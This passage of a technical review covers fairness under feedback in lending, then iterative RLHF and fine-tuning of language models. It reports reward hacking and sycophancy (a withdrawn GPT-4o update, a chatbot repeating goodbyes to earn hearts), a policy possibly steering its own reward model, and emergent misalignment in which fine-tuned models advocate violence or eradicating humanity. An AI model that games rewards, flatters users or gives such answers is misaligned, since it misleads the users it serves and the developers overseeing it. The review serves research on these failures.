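For example, suppose 1,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group have repayment chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Repaying raises a borrower's repayment chance by 5 percentage points, and defaulting lowers it by 10. The table shows how profit changes when the lender lowers its cutoff and keeps it the same in both rounds. Profit is measured in units of the profit on one repaid loan.

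| Lowest repayment chance accepted | Change in first-round profit | Change in second-round profit | Rejected in second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | 0 | 0 | 84.5% |
| 81.3% | −1.2 | +3.9 | 82.7% |
| 79.3% | −4.8 | +5.4 | 80.9% |
| 77.3% | −10.8 | +4.7 | 79.1% |

In the second round, a cutoff of 79.3% gives the lender more profit than either higher cutoff and rejects fewer people. Any weight that led to one of those higher cutoffs is therefore worse on both counts. The newly accepted applicants all have repayment chances above two thirds, so their expected repayment chances rise too.

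The definition of dominance uses only the population after deployment, so it leaves out the first-round cost. Over both rounds, the lender gains 2.7 at a cutoff of 81.3% and 0.6 at 79.3%, but loses 6.1 at 77.3%. A small enough reduction in the cutoff still gives the lender a net gain, because the first-round cost grows with the square of the reduction, while the later gain initially grows in proportion to it. Larger fairness weights could look better under this definition than they would if both rounds were counted.

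### Helping the worst-off group or closing the gap

The result depends on how the lender measures unfairness. Suppose it rejects 60% of one group and 30% of the other. The Rawlsian measure is the rejection rate of the worse-off group, which is 60%. The egalitarian measure is the gap between the two rates, which is 30 percentage points. The lender can reduce the Rawlsian measure only by rejecting fewer people from the worse-off group, but it can also reduce the egalitarian measure by rejecting more people from the better-off group.

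Under Rawlsian fairness, a higher fairness weight never lowers either group's acceptance rate. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if the break-even condition holds for the disadvantaged group, every weight from zero up to some positive level is dominated. They assume that people with higher scores are more likely to repay, that a rejection never raises a score, and that the policy does not change how likely people with a given score are to repay.

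Egalitarian fairness also raises the cutoff for the advantaged group, so the lender turns away people in that group who would have become profitable. A fairer policy then dominates only if the lender gains more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the advantaged group, since that would open a gap in the opposite direction.

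Valdrighi and colleagues tested this by simulating 500,000 applicants, using the 2003 credit data, and comparing 200 fairness weights. A repaid loan earned 1 and a default cost 5. A default lowered the applicant's score by 150 points and a rejection lowered it by 50. At zero weight, the cutoff for Black applicants, the disadvantaged group, was about 655. These are the results under Rawlsian fairness:

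| Points gained by repaying | Dominated weights | Cutoff for Black applicants at the first weight not dominated |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

The cutoff for white applicants did not change. The more a repayment helped a borrower's score, the wider the range of weights that were too low for both sides. The weights would not carry over to another lender, because the researchers rescaled the lender's loss and the unfairness by their ranges before combining them.

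The 50-point penalty for rejection does not cause these results, because rejected applicants stay rejected and add nothing to this lender's loss, however far their scores fall. But the penalty does affect whether a loan looks good for a borrower. When repaying adds 37.5 points, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 80%, but it is better than losing 50 points through rejection if that chance is above 53%. Because the fairness measure counts rejections rather than scores, one policy can dominate another while lowering the expected scores of some people it newly accepts.

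Under egalitarian fairness, by contrast, when repaying a loan added 75 points to a borrower's credit score, a fairness weight near 0.4 raised the cutoff for white applicants from about 600 to 700. White applicants made up 88% of the population, so the lender lost more on them than it gained from extra loans to Black applicants. Its deployed loss was lowest at a weight of zero, so the trade-off between profit and fairness persisted after deployment.

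### Better accuracy from less creditworthy borrowers

Suppose the lender measures its loss by accuracy, so a default on an approved loan counts the same as rejecting someone who would have repaid. The break-even chance of repayment is then 50%. Suppose also that repaying a loan doesn't change a borrower's chance of repaying the next one, while defaulting cuts it from 50% to 20%.

If the lender rejects a break-even applicant, it faces the same 50% chance of error when that person returns. If it accepts, half of these borrowers repay and remain just as hard to predict. The other half default, which lowers their chance of repaying a later loan to 20%, so the lender can reject them with only a 20% chance of error. The average later error falls from 50% to 35%, and so does the average chance of repayment.

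In a simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, scores could only fall, and only after a default. As the fairness weight rose, Black applicants became less likely to repay. Accuracy improved, so small weights were dominated by larger ones when loss was based on accuracy. When loss was based on profit, the lender never did better than at zero weight, because correctly rejecting a borrower who has become unlikely to repay earns it nothing.

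Some fairness measures have a similar flaw. One measure counts only rejected people who would have repaid. If rejection harms people's prospects more than default does, a higher cutoff can lower this measure, because some of the people it excludes become less likely to repay and no longer count as wrongly rejected.

### A fixed policy, applied twice

Valdrighi and colleagues analyze one step with a fixed policy. The lender fits the policy once, its decisions change people's scores, and it applies the same policy to the same people again. The researchers leave repeated retraining to future work.

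Under their assumptions, a refit at zero weight would return the same cutoff, because the most profitable cutoff depends only on the lender's costs and the repayment chance at each score, and the model holds both fixed. The policy is therefore stable in the sense used earlier, even where a fairer policy has a lower deployed loss, and a lender that refits for profit alone would never find the fairer policy. At a positive weight, a refit could move the cutoffs, because unfairness also depends on how many people have each score. The one-step result does not show where those moves would end.

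*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes one-step models as a practical choice, since other influences may matter more over longer periods. Liu and colleagues make this case for lending, where the wider economy could outweigh the effect of the lender's decisions. Other researchers model many rounds of decisions, in which a lender weighs fairness now against later effects. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) objects that existing frameworks of this kind omit how people change the dynamics when they respond strategically to a policy.

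### Escaping the conflict between fairness criteria

Equal error rates and equal predictive values conflict when groups have different outcome rates, but a policy that changes behaviour can bring the outcome rates together. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B are skilled workers, and an employer hires 80% of skilled applicants and 20% of unskilled ones from each group. The error rates are equal, but 86% of the people hired from group A are skilled, compared with 73% from group B. The hiring rates also differ, at 56% and 44%. If training raised the skilled share of group B to 60%, the same hiring pattern would make all of these figures equal across the two groups.

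Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, ask when a policy could make outcome rates equal across groups. They start from an impossibility theorem about three fairness criteria, including equal acceptance rates. No policy can satisfy any two of the criteria unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal outcome rates. Researchers usually treat equal outcome rates as a matter of luck, because a policymaker cannot change the outcomes in a static population. A policymaker who can influence outcomes may be able to make the rates equal.

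Somerstep and colleagues set two goals for the population after people have responded to the policy. Equality of responses means that the groups have the same rate of good outcomes, such as being skilled. Equality of treatment means that all three criteria hold. For two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, a hiring policy achieves both goals if the groups have the same share of workers who are skilled, the same share who are hired, and the same share who are both.

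In this model, suppose two groups differ in their initial skills or in the cost of training. An employer that can set only a hiring cutoff on one test cannot close the gap between them while keeping error rates equal. To close the gap, the employer must give the lagging group a stronger incentive to train, which requires a different cutoff for that group, but equal error rates require the same cutoff for both.

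An employer that assesses several skills has more freedom because it can choose how much weight to give each skill, separately for each group. The weights on skills that workers can improve determine how much they train. The weights on characteristics they cannot change affect who gets hired without affecting incentives to train, so the employer can use them to equalize the error rates across groups. Somerstep and colleagues prove that suitable policies exist when there are enough characteristics of both kinds. The proof assumes normally distributed skills, training costs that rise with the square of effort, and only one of the two disadvantages at a time, though they also give a numerical example with both.

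Equal treatment here means equal rates, not the same rule for everyone. The employer needs different weights for each group, and Valdrighi and colleagues note that the law may restrict group-specific cutoffs in areas such as lending. This weakens Somerstep and colleagues' suggestion that their approach could help where unequal treatment is illegal.

The employer must also know how workers will respond to any policy it might choose, and be able to find the best policy given those responses. Somerstep and colleagues assume both. In their simulated labour market, their method almost eliminated unfairness among the workers used to fit the policy, but sampling error left some among new workers.

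A single policy has to equalize skills and error rates at the same time. If an employer used one policy to equalize skills and then switched to another to equalize error rates, workers would respond to the second policy and the skill gap could reopen. Somerstep and colleagues warn that alternating between the two policies could become a cycle that achieves neither goal.

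## Does retraining the reward model keep a language model aligned?

Fairness constraints add a goal that an operator's own loss leaves out. Omitted goals are a harder problem for developers of language models. A lender eventually learns that a loan was bad when the borrower defaults, but developers see no such event that shows whether an answer was helpful or honest. They therefore train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and use its scores to train the language model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model is the policy, and it is aligned to the extent that it does what people want, regardless of its score.

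In iterative RLHF, the developer also retrains the reward model on the latest policy's answers, so each policy affects the scores used to train the next one.

### How the loop works

1. The developer fine-tunes a language model on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model, which is also the first policy.
2. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose the better one.
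3. The developer fits the reward model to these choices.
4. The developer trains the policy to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.
5. The developer returns to step 2 with the new policy.

Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. In step 3, the usual assumption is that people prefer y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance. Step 4 maximizes the average of

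r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Step 4 moves the policy towards answers unlike those that people compared in step 2, and the reward model is least reliable on such answers. Training favours answers that score highly, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. Repeating step 2 is meant to fix this by showing people the overrated answers, so that the next reward model scores them lower.

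### Evidence that fresh feedback helps

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this loop with a 410-million-parameter policy. They used a separate 7-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and compared the reward model's scores with its "true" scores. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from the reference model. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive at similar distances, and the gap between the two scores had narrowed. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overrating remained.

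The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from the reference model each round. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy didn't recover from early overtraining, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The simulated judge's scores defined quality, so the experiment could not detect errors that human judges would make.

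*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence from a deployed product, describing 15 successive versions of a model behind Meta's social chat characters. Paid annotators compared responses, and the developers retrained the reward model as new batches of comparisons came in. The table gives the share of comparisons from live chats that each reward model predicted correctly, where 50% is chance.

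| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Without retraining, the September reward model's accuracy would have fallen to little better than chance within a month. The new policies may not explain the whole drop, since the product was changing too. Retraining on all the data restored accuracy on new batches without reducing it on old ones.

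Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long randomized tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in use per active user. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of responses that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Training the policy on prompts from the latest model's conversations also led to 10.6% more use per active user than training it on prompts from earlier versions. Engagement was the company's goal, but higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean that users were better off.

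### How retraining can leave an error in place

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeatedly retraining the reward model can also reinforce the errors it is meant to remove. In their simplest simulation, a response has 50 numerical features, and only three matter to people. The reward model is a weighted sum of all 50 and starts with small random weights on the 47 irrelevant ones. Over 300 rounds, ordinary training increased the irrelevant features, and the true value of the responses fell.

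A version with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose a response has an amount of detail, a, and an amount of flattery, b. People like a detail level of 3 and no flattery, and the true value of a response is

U = 10 exp(−0.3[(a − 3)² + b²]).

The reward model's score is w₁a + w₂b. Subtracting 0.1(a² + b²) from the score stands in for the reference-model penalty, so the best policy has a = 5w₁ and b = 5w₂. The weights start at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.3, so the reward model wrongly rewards flattery. Each round, the developer slightly corrects the weights based on the latest response and its true value. The table shows selected rounds.

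| Detail | Flattery | Reward model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 3.77 |
| 2.40 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 3.40 |
| 2.64 | 1.98 | 2.18 | 2.97 |
| 2.85 | 2.13 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

At first the reward model underrates the response. The correction raises both weights in proportion, because one response is enough to tell that the total score was too low, but not which feature deserved the credit. The policy then increases detail and flattery together, so the next response has the same 4:3 mix. Retraining stops when the score matches the true value. A developer who checked the reward model on new responses would find no error, although people value those responses at only 2.53 out of 10. Gauthier and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their own example settles in the same way.

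### The term that ordinary training leaves out

Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters, and φ*(θ) their values after retraining on that policy's responses. Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's average score minus the reference penalty. If the developer accounts for retraining, the quantity to maximize is J(θ, φ*(θ)), and its slope is

∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

Ordinary training uses only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, measures how changing the policy affects its future scores by changing the next reward model. Plain refitting in the earlier lending examples left out a similar term in the slope of the deployed loss.

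Including the second term is equivalent to training the policy on a different score, the effective reward:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

- r(x, y) is the score from the reward model after it has been refitted to the current policy's responses.
- I(x, y) is the influence of a response, meaning how far each reward-model parameter would move if that response became slightly more common in the training data. It equals −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x, y), where ∇ℓ is the slope of the reward model's loss on that response and H is the curvature of its total loss.
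- g is the change in the policy's average score per unit change in each reward-model parameter.
- The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

If the policy produces an overrated response more often, retraining will usually lower the scores of similar responses. The second term subtracts this future drop from the response's current score, and it usually adds to the score of an underrated response.

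The effective reward should give better results when the reward model is fit with squared error. If the reward model has an unpenalized constant term and an exact fit, its average score on the policy's responses equals their average true value. Maximizing the score after retraining is then the same as maximizing true value, apart from the reference penalty. In the two-feature example, where the reward model can match the value of whichever single response it sees, the best choice would be 2.9 units of detail and no flattery, with a true value of 9.97.

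This reasoning does not apply to the pairwise comparisons that developers normally use, because a constant added to every score cancels out. Gauthier and colleagues derive an effective reward for that case too, but they do not prove that maximizing it improves the responses. A policy that accounts for its influence on the reward model could in principle use that influence to get undeserved scores.

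The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that each policy leads to exactly one best-fitting reward model. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition. Gauthier and colleagues checked one of their small networks at 81 points during training, and the condition failed at every one.

### Testing a correction

The exact correction requires inverting H, which has a row and a column for every reward-model parameter. Gauthier and colleagues replace it with a cheaper approximation, which for squared error adds

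−γ (r(x, y) − U(x, y)) ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

to the score. Here U is the true value, ∇r is the slope of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the correction. An overrated response loses the most when a small change in the parameters would greatly change its score. The approximation treats H as the identity matrix, uses each response's own slope instead of the average, and evaluates everything at the current parameters.

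Developers don't know U, so a second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the last update. If retraining has just lowered a response's score from 5 to 4, the reward model was probably overrating it, and lookahead lowers the score further.

The first test used the version with true values, on a policy with ten features and a reward model with two layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training approached the best response and then drifted away, while corrected training reached it.

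Simpler changes also worked. Ordinary training largely avoided the problem with 256 units per layer, and it came close to the best response when the small reward model kept training on all past data. Keeping only the latest 500 responses did not reliably help. Wolf and colleagues likewise found that pooling all comparisons works best. Old comparisons contain combinations of features that the current policy no longer produces, and the two-feature example lacks this information.

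The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the small model from the earlier Verilog experiment. The policy generated eight short answers to each of 500 prompts, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring answer, with or without a correction. They then compared the resulting models on 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, using another language model as judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
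|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using true preferences, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

A real developer could use only the lookahead correction, and its advantage is small (p = 0.03). The experiments used one random seed throughout, so the p-value doesn't account for variation between training runs. All three models scored about 49% on a general knowledge test.

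The "true preferences" came from a frozen copy of the starting model, not from people, and this copy scored an answer higher when it assigned the text a higher probability. The stronger correction may therefore have helped partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point. That policy also refused to answer some questions, such as what percentage of the brain people use.

The researchers compared the trained models with one another but not with the model before training, so the test does not show that ordinary training made the model worse. They also retrained only the reward model's final layer, which limited its ability to correct errors. The evidence that the loop can reinforce errors therefore comes mainly from theory and small simulations. It is still unknown whether the loop does so in a large model with a large reward model and pooled data.

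### What the reference-model penalty prevents

The penalty in step 4 limits how far a policy can move towards answers that the reward model was not trained on. The penalty does not supply the missing steering term, because it doesn't depend on the reward model's parameters. Gauthier and colleagues note that the steering term is the same whichever reference model the developer chooses.

In the two-feature example, a stronger penalty reduces detail and flattery together and leaves their 4:3 mix unchanged. Making the penalty about 3.3 times as strong would raise the final true value from 2.53 to 3.78, the highest value possible with that mix. Increasing the penalty further would lower the value because the responses would have too little detail. The penalty can therefore limit the damage from a wrong reward without correcting what the policy learns to do.

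How far the policy drifts also depends on whether the reference stays fixed. If each round measures distance from the previous policy, every update can be small while the total distance from the original keeps growing. Wolf and colleagues saw this accumulation when they didn't restart from the original model. Nie and colleagues describe a training loss at Meta whose reference is a moving average of the initial and later versions, so it gradually follows the policy.

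The twelfth version failed despite these safeguards. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's response above the old one's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful releases. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new version's response higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had overfitted the policy to the first reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep the new version's win rate below 65%. The next three versions improved engagement again.

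### Training on users' reactions

Annotators are expensive, and their preferences may differ from those of ordinary users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Users did this for about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier models, the predicted rate of heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate.

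The researchers then trained two policies on a mix of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per policy, both received more hearts than a baseline trained without predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
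| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to someone who was still typing. Both trained policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Training included a reference-model penalty, but such a penalty hardly discourages a change like this. It measures the policy's distance from the reference model as the average log ratio of their probabilities, in nats. A policy could raise the share of responses containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% while moving only 0.017 nats per response. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, true scores collapsed at around 200 nats. A repeated phrase or a shift in tone can therefore be obvious to users while barely affecting the penalty.

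Retraining the reward model might correct the goodbyes. If the policy said goodbye in the middle of conversations, where users rarely leave hearts, the new data would weaken the link between goodbyes and hearts. But if users really do leave more hearts for cheerful messages, the same data would not correct the more cheerful tone that training also produced. Retraining makes the reward model better at predicting hearts, but it cannot show whether hearts are the right goal. The live test covered only one round of training on hearts, so it does not show what a second round would do.

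Nie and colleagues decided against using user reactions directly as a reward. They found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often don't give one after a useful clarifying question. Predicted reactions still helped them choose examples for fine-tuning.

The developers also found a feedback route that bypasses the reward model. The average number of emojis per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, even after they removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored. The policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so they had to clean the training prompts as well.

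### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

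The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the shift toward flattery. In some cases, the model's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse.

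The checks before release mostly looked good. In a small live test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI attributes the failure to the reward signals in a single update, so the case is not direct evidence for the loop that Gauthier and colleagues describe. The developers used new data as well as old, since the live test measured how people responded to the new model. The measured score improved while the model got worse at what OpenAI wanted from it.

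Retraining the reward model on more feedback of the same kind may not keep a language model aligned. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that when people's choices favour answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Retraining it on new choices by the same people would teach it this again, even if it predicted those choices accurately.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for flattery before releases and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when live tests looked good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to train on. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to predict than hearts.

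## What happens to safety training when a deployed language model is fine-tuned on new data?

Updates that use no reward model can also weaken safety training. Many organisations take a chat model that its developer trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tune it on their own records, such as support messages or loan decisions. The loss on the new task falls, but the loss on the earlier safety behaviour can rise, even without feedback between the model and its data. The new records contain few harmful requests, so an operator who tests the update on similar records won't see this rise.

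### Two losses, only one of them in training

Let θ be the model's weights. The two losses are

L_task(θ) = average of −log p(desired answer | prompt; θ) over the new examples

L_safe(θ) = average of −log p(safe answer | harmful request; θ) over harmful requests.

Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the deployed weights and minimizes only L_task. Nothing in that objective holds the safety behaviour in place.

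Suppose a model has just two adjustable numbers: a, how readily it answers any request, and b, how much it knows about the new task. Both start at 0, and the losses are

L_task = (a + b − 2)² and L_safe = a².

Every point where a + b = 2 has zero task loss, and one of these points, (0, 2), also has zero safety loss. But the task loss has the same slope in a and b, so training in small steps raises them together and stops at (1, 1), where the safety loss is 1. Adding λL_safe to the objective makes (0, 2) the only minimum for any positive λ.

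Some tasks conflict with the earlier behaviour. If the task loss were (a − 1)² + (b − 1)², the task would require a = 1. Adding λL_safe would move the minimum to a = 1/(1 + λ) and b = 1, so the model would perform somewhat worse on the task. The table compares both tasks, with λ = 1 wherever there is a penalty.

| What training minimizes | Flexible task: task loss | Safety loss | Conflicting task: task loss | Safety loss |
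|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Task loss + safety loss | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Task loss + squared distance from the start | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Task loss, with a fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The distance penalty raises the task loss more because it also limits changes to b, which doesn't affect safety. Even under conflict, a little protection adds little to the task loss. With λ = 0.1, the safety loss falls from 1 to 0.83 and the task loss rises to 0.008.

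Learning a real task can conflict with preserving a model's other behaviour. The method in *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) chooses training examples that should improve the new task without disturbing other behaviour. It lost some accuracy on medical questions because most of the examples that helped also affected the behaviour it was meant to preserve.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the new data is harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, then tested the models on 330 harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, the share of responses that received the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.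 Training on Dolly also raised the share for both models.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 runs. The table covers the 15 runs per model that used LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

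| Model | Compliance before | Runs with a rise of 10 points or more | Compliance after those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |
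| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |

General instruction data weakened safety training the most. Maths problems and medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, although maths raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Updating all the weights weakened safety training more than LoRA did, producing compliance rates of 41% to 84%. Compliance also varied by up to 26 points between runs that differed only in their random seed.

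After fine-tuning, the models' activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each model's activations before fine-tuning and applied it unchanged afterwards. At the end of the user's request, it still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 models. At the last position before the answer, the runs that weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the other runs. This looks more like a change in the readiness to answer (a in the example) than like forgetting. However, the classifier cannot show whether the model uses the information in its activations.

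Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when it improves performance on the new task. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports that training a small multilingual model on news summaries raised its summarization score by 8.2 points, but also raised its rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 4.5 points. In a separate test, random weight changes as large as those from an instruction fine-tune produced no detectable rise in unsafe answers, so the direction of the update matters as well as its size. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, training on 5,000 real customer messages about bookings reduced clear refusals of harmful requests from an average of 42.6% to single digits.

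But the loss of safety may be partly temporary. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models for five passes through each dataset and measured both safety and accuracy on the new task. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, and a 4-billion-parameter model became safer. Accuracy was usually highest at the end, so operators who choose the most accurate version would tend to pick a late version. Cao and colleagues stopped after 1,600 examples, which may be close to the point when harmful answers are most common.

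Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that some of the apparent harm was measurement error. After training on multiple-choice questions, models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour widely

Weaker refusal means that a model complies with harmful requests it would once have declined. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task gives harmful answers to unrelated, often innocent questions. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

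How often fine-tuning makes a model misaligned depends on the training data. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on flawed answers in four subjects, then asked it general questions. Before training, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, meaning coherent but harmful according to an automated judge. The rate rose to 4% after training on insecure code, 20% after bad medical advice, 25% after bad legal advice and 26% after bad security advice. Training on correct answers in the same subjects led to rates of at most 1.3%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% after narrow training on medicine, finance or sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data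 raised the rate from 0% to 40.7%.

Many of these studies rely on variants of the same eight questions, which can miss the effect. Domingues and colleagues trained each of eight models on 13 datasets, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They scored each change as a share of the largest possible increase. On average, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

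Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the increase was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma and Qwen are the newest models in the study, but this is weak evidence that newer models resist the effect. Domingues and colleagues note that LoRA changed only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Ministral's score may also be inflated, because training made the model less capable as well as less aligned.

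The risk seems much smaller for an operator with ordinary data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found the effect mostly with deliberately wrong synthetic answers. With human-written datasets, bad data led to only slightly more misalignment than good data, and many of the misaligned answers were close to incoherent. Harmless data can still cause some misalignment. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on unusual aesthetic tastes and on scatological preferences. They judged 5.9% of the coherent answers misaligned in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

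Researchers disagree about why training a model on one subject can make it misaligned on others. One explanation, which Kaczér and colleagues attribute to Soligo and colleagues, is that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than becoming misaligned on one subject only. Similarly, training in the two-number example stopped at (1, 1) because it is the closest point to the start with zero task loss, while the safe solution, (0, 2), is farther away.

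### What each constraint costs

The most direct way to constrain fine-tuning is to mix examples of the earlier behaviour into the new data, which adds an estimate of L_safe to the objective. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to between 20% and 22%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Kaczér and colleagues had more success against emergent misalignment by adding 5% harmless conversations to the training data. They chose conversations that misaligned models found much less likely than an aligned model did, and left out refusals because these had made the trained model less coherent. They compared this method with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, like the reference-model penalty in RLHF.

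The first results column shows the average rate of misaligned answers after training on the four flawed datasets. The other columns show accuracy after separate training on harmless tasks: arithmetic in which symbols such as + and × swap meanings, questions in Faroese, and school maths taught to a smaller model by reinforcement learning.

| Constraint | Misaligned answers | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese | Maths |
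|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 66.3% |
| None | 18.8% | 34.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| 5% random conversations | 2.2% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| 5% selected conversations | 1.0% | 35.7% | 40.3% | – |
| Distance penalty on predictions | 1.6% | 0.3% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
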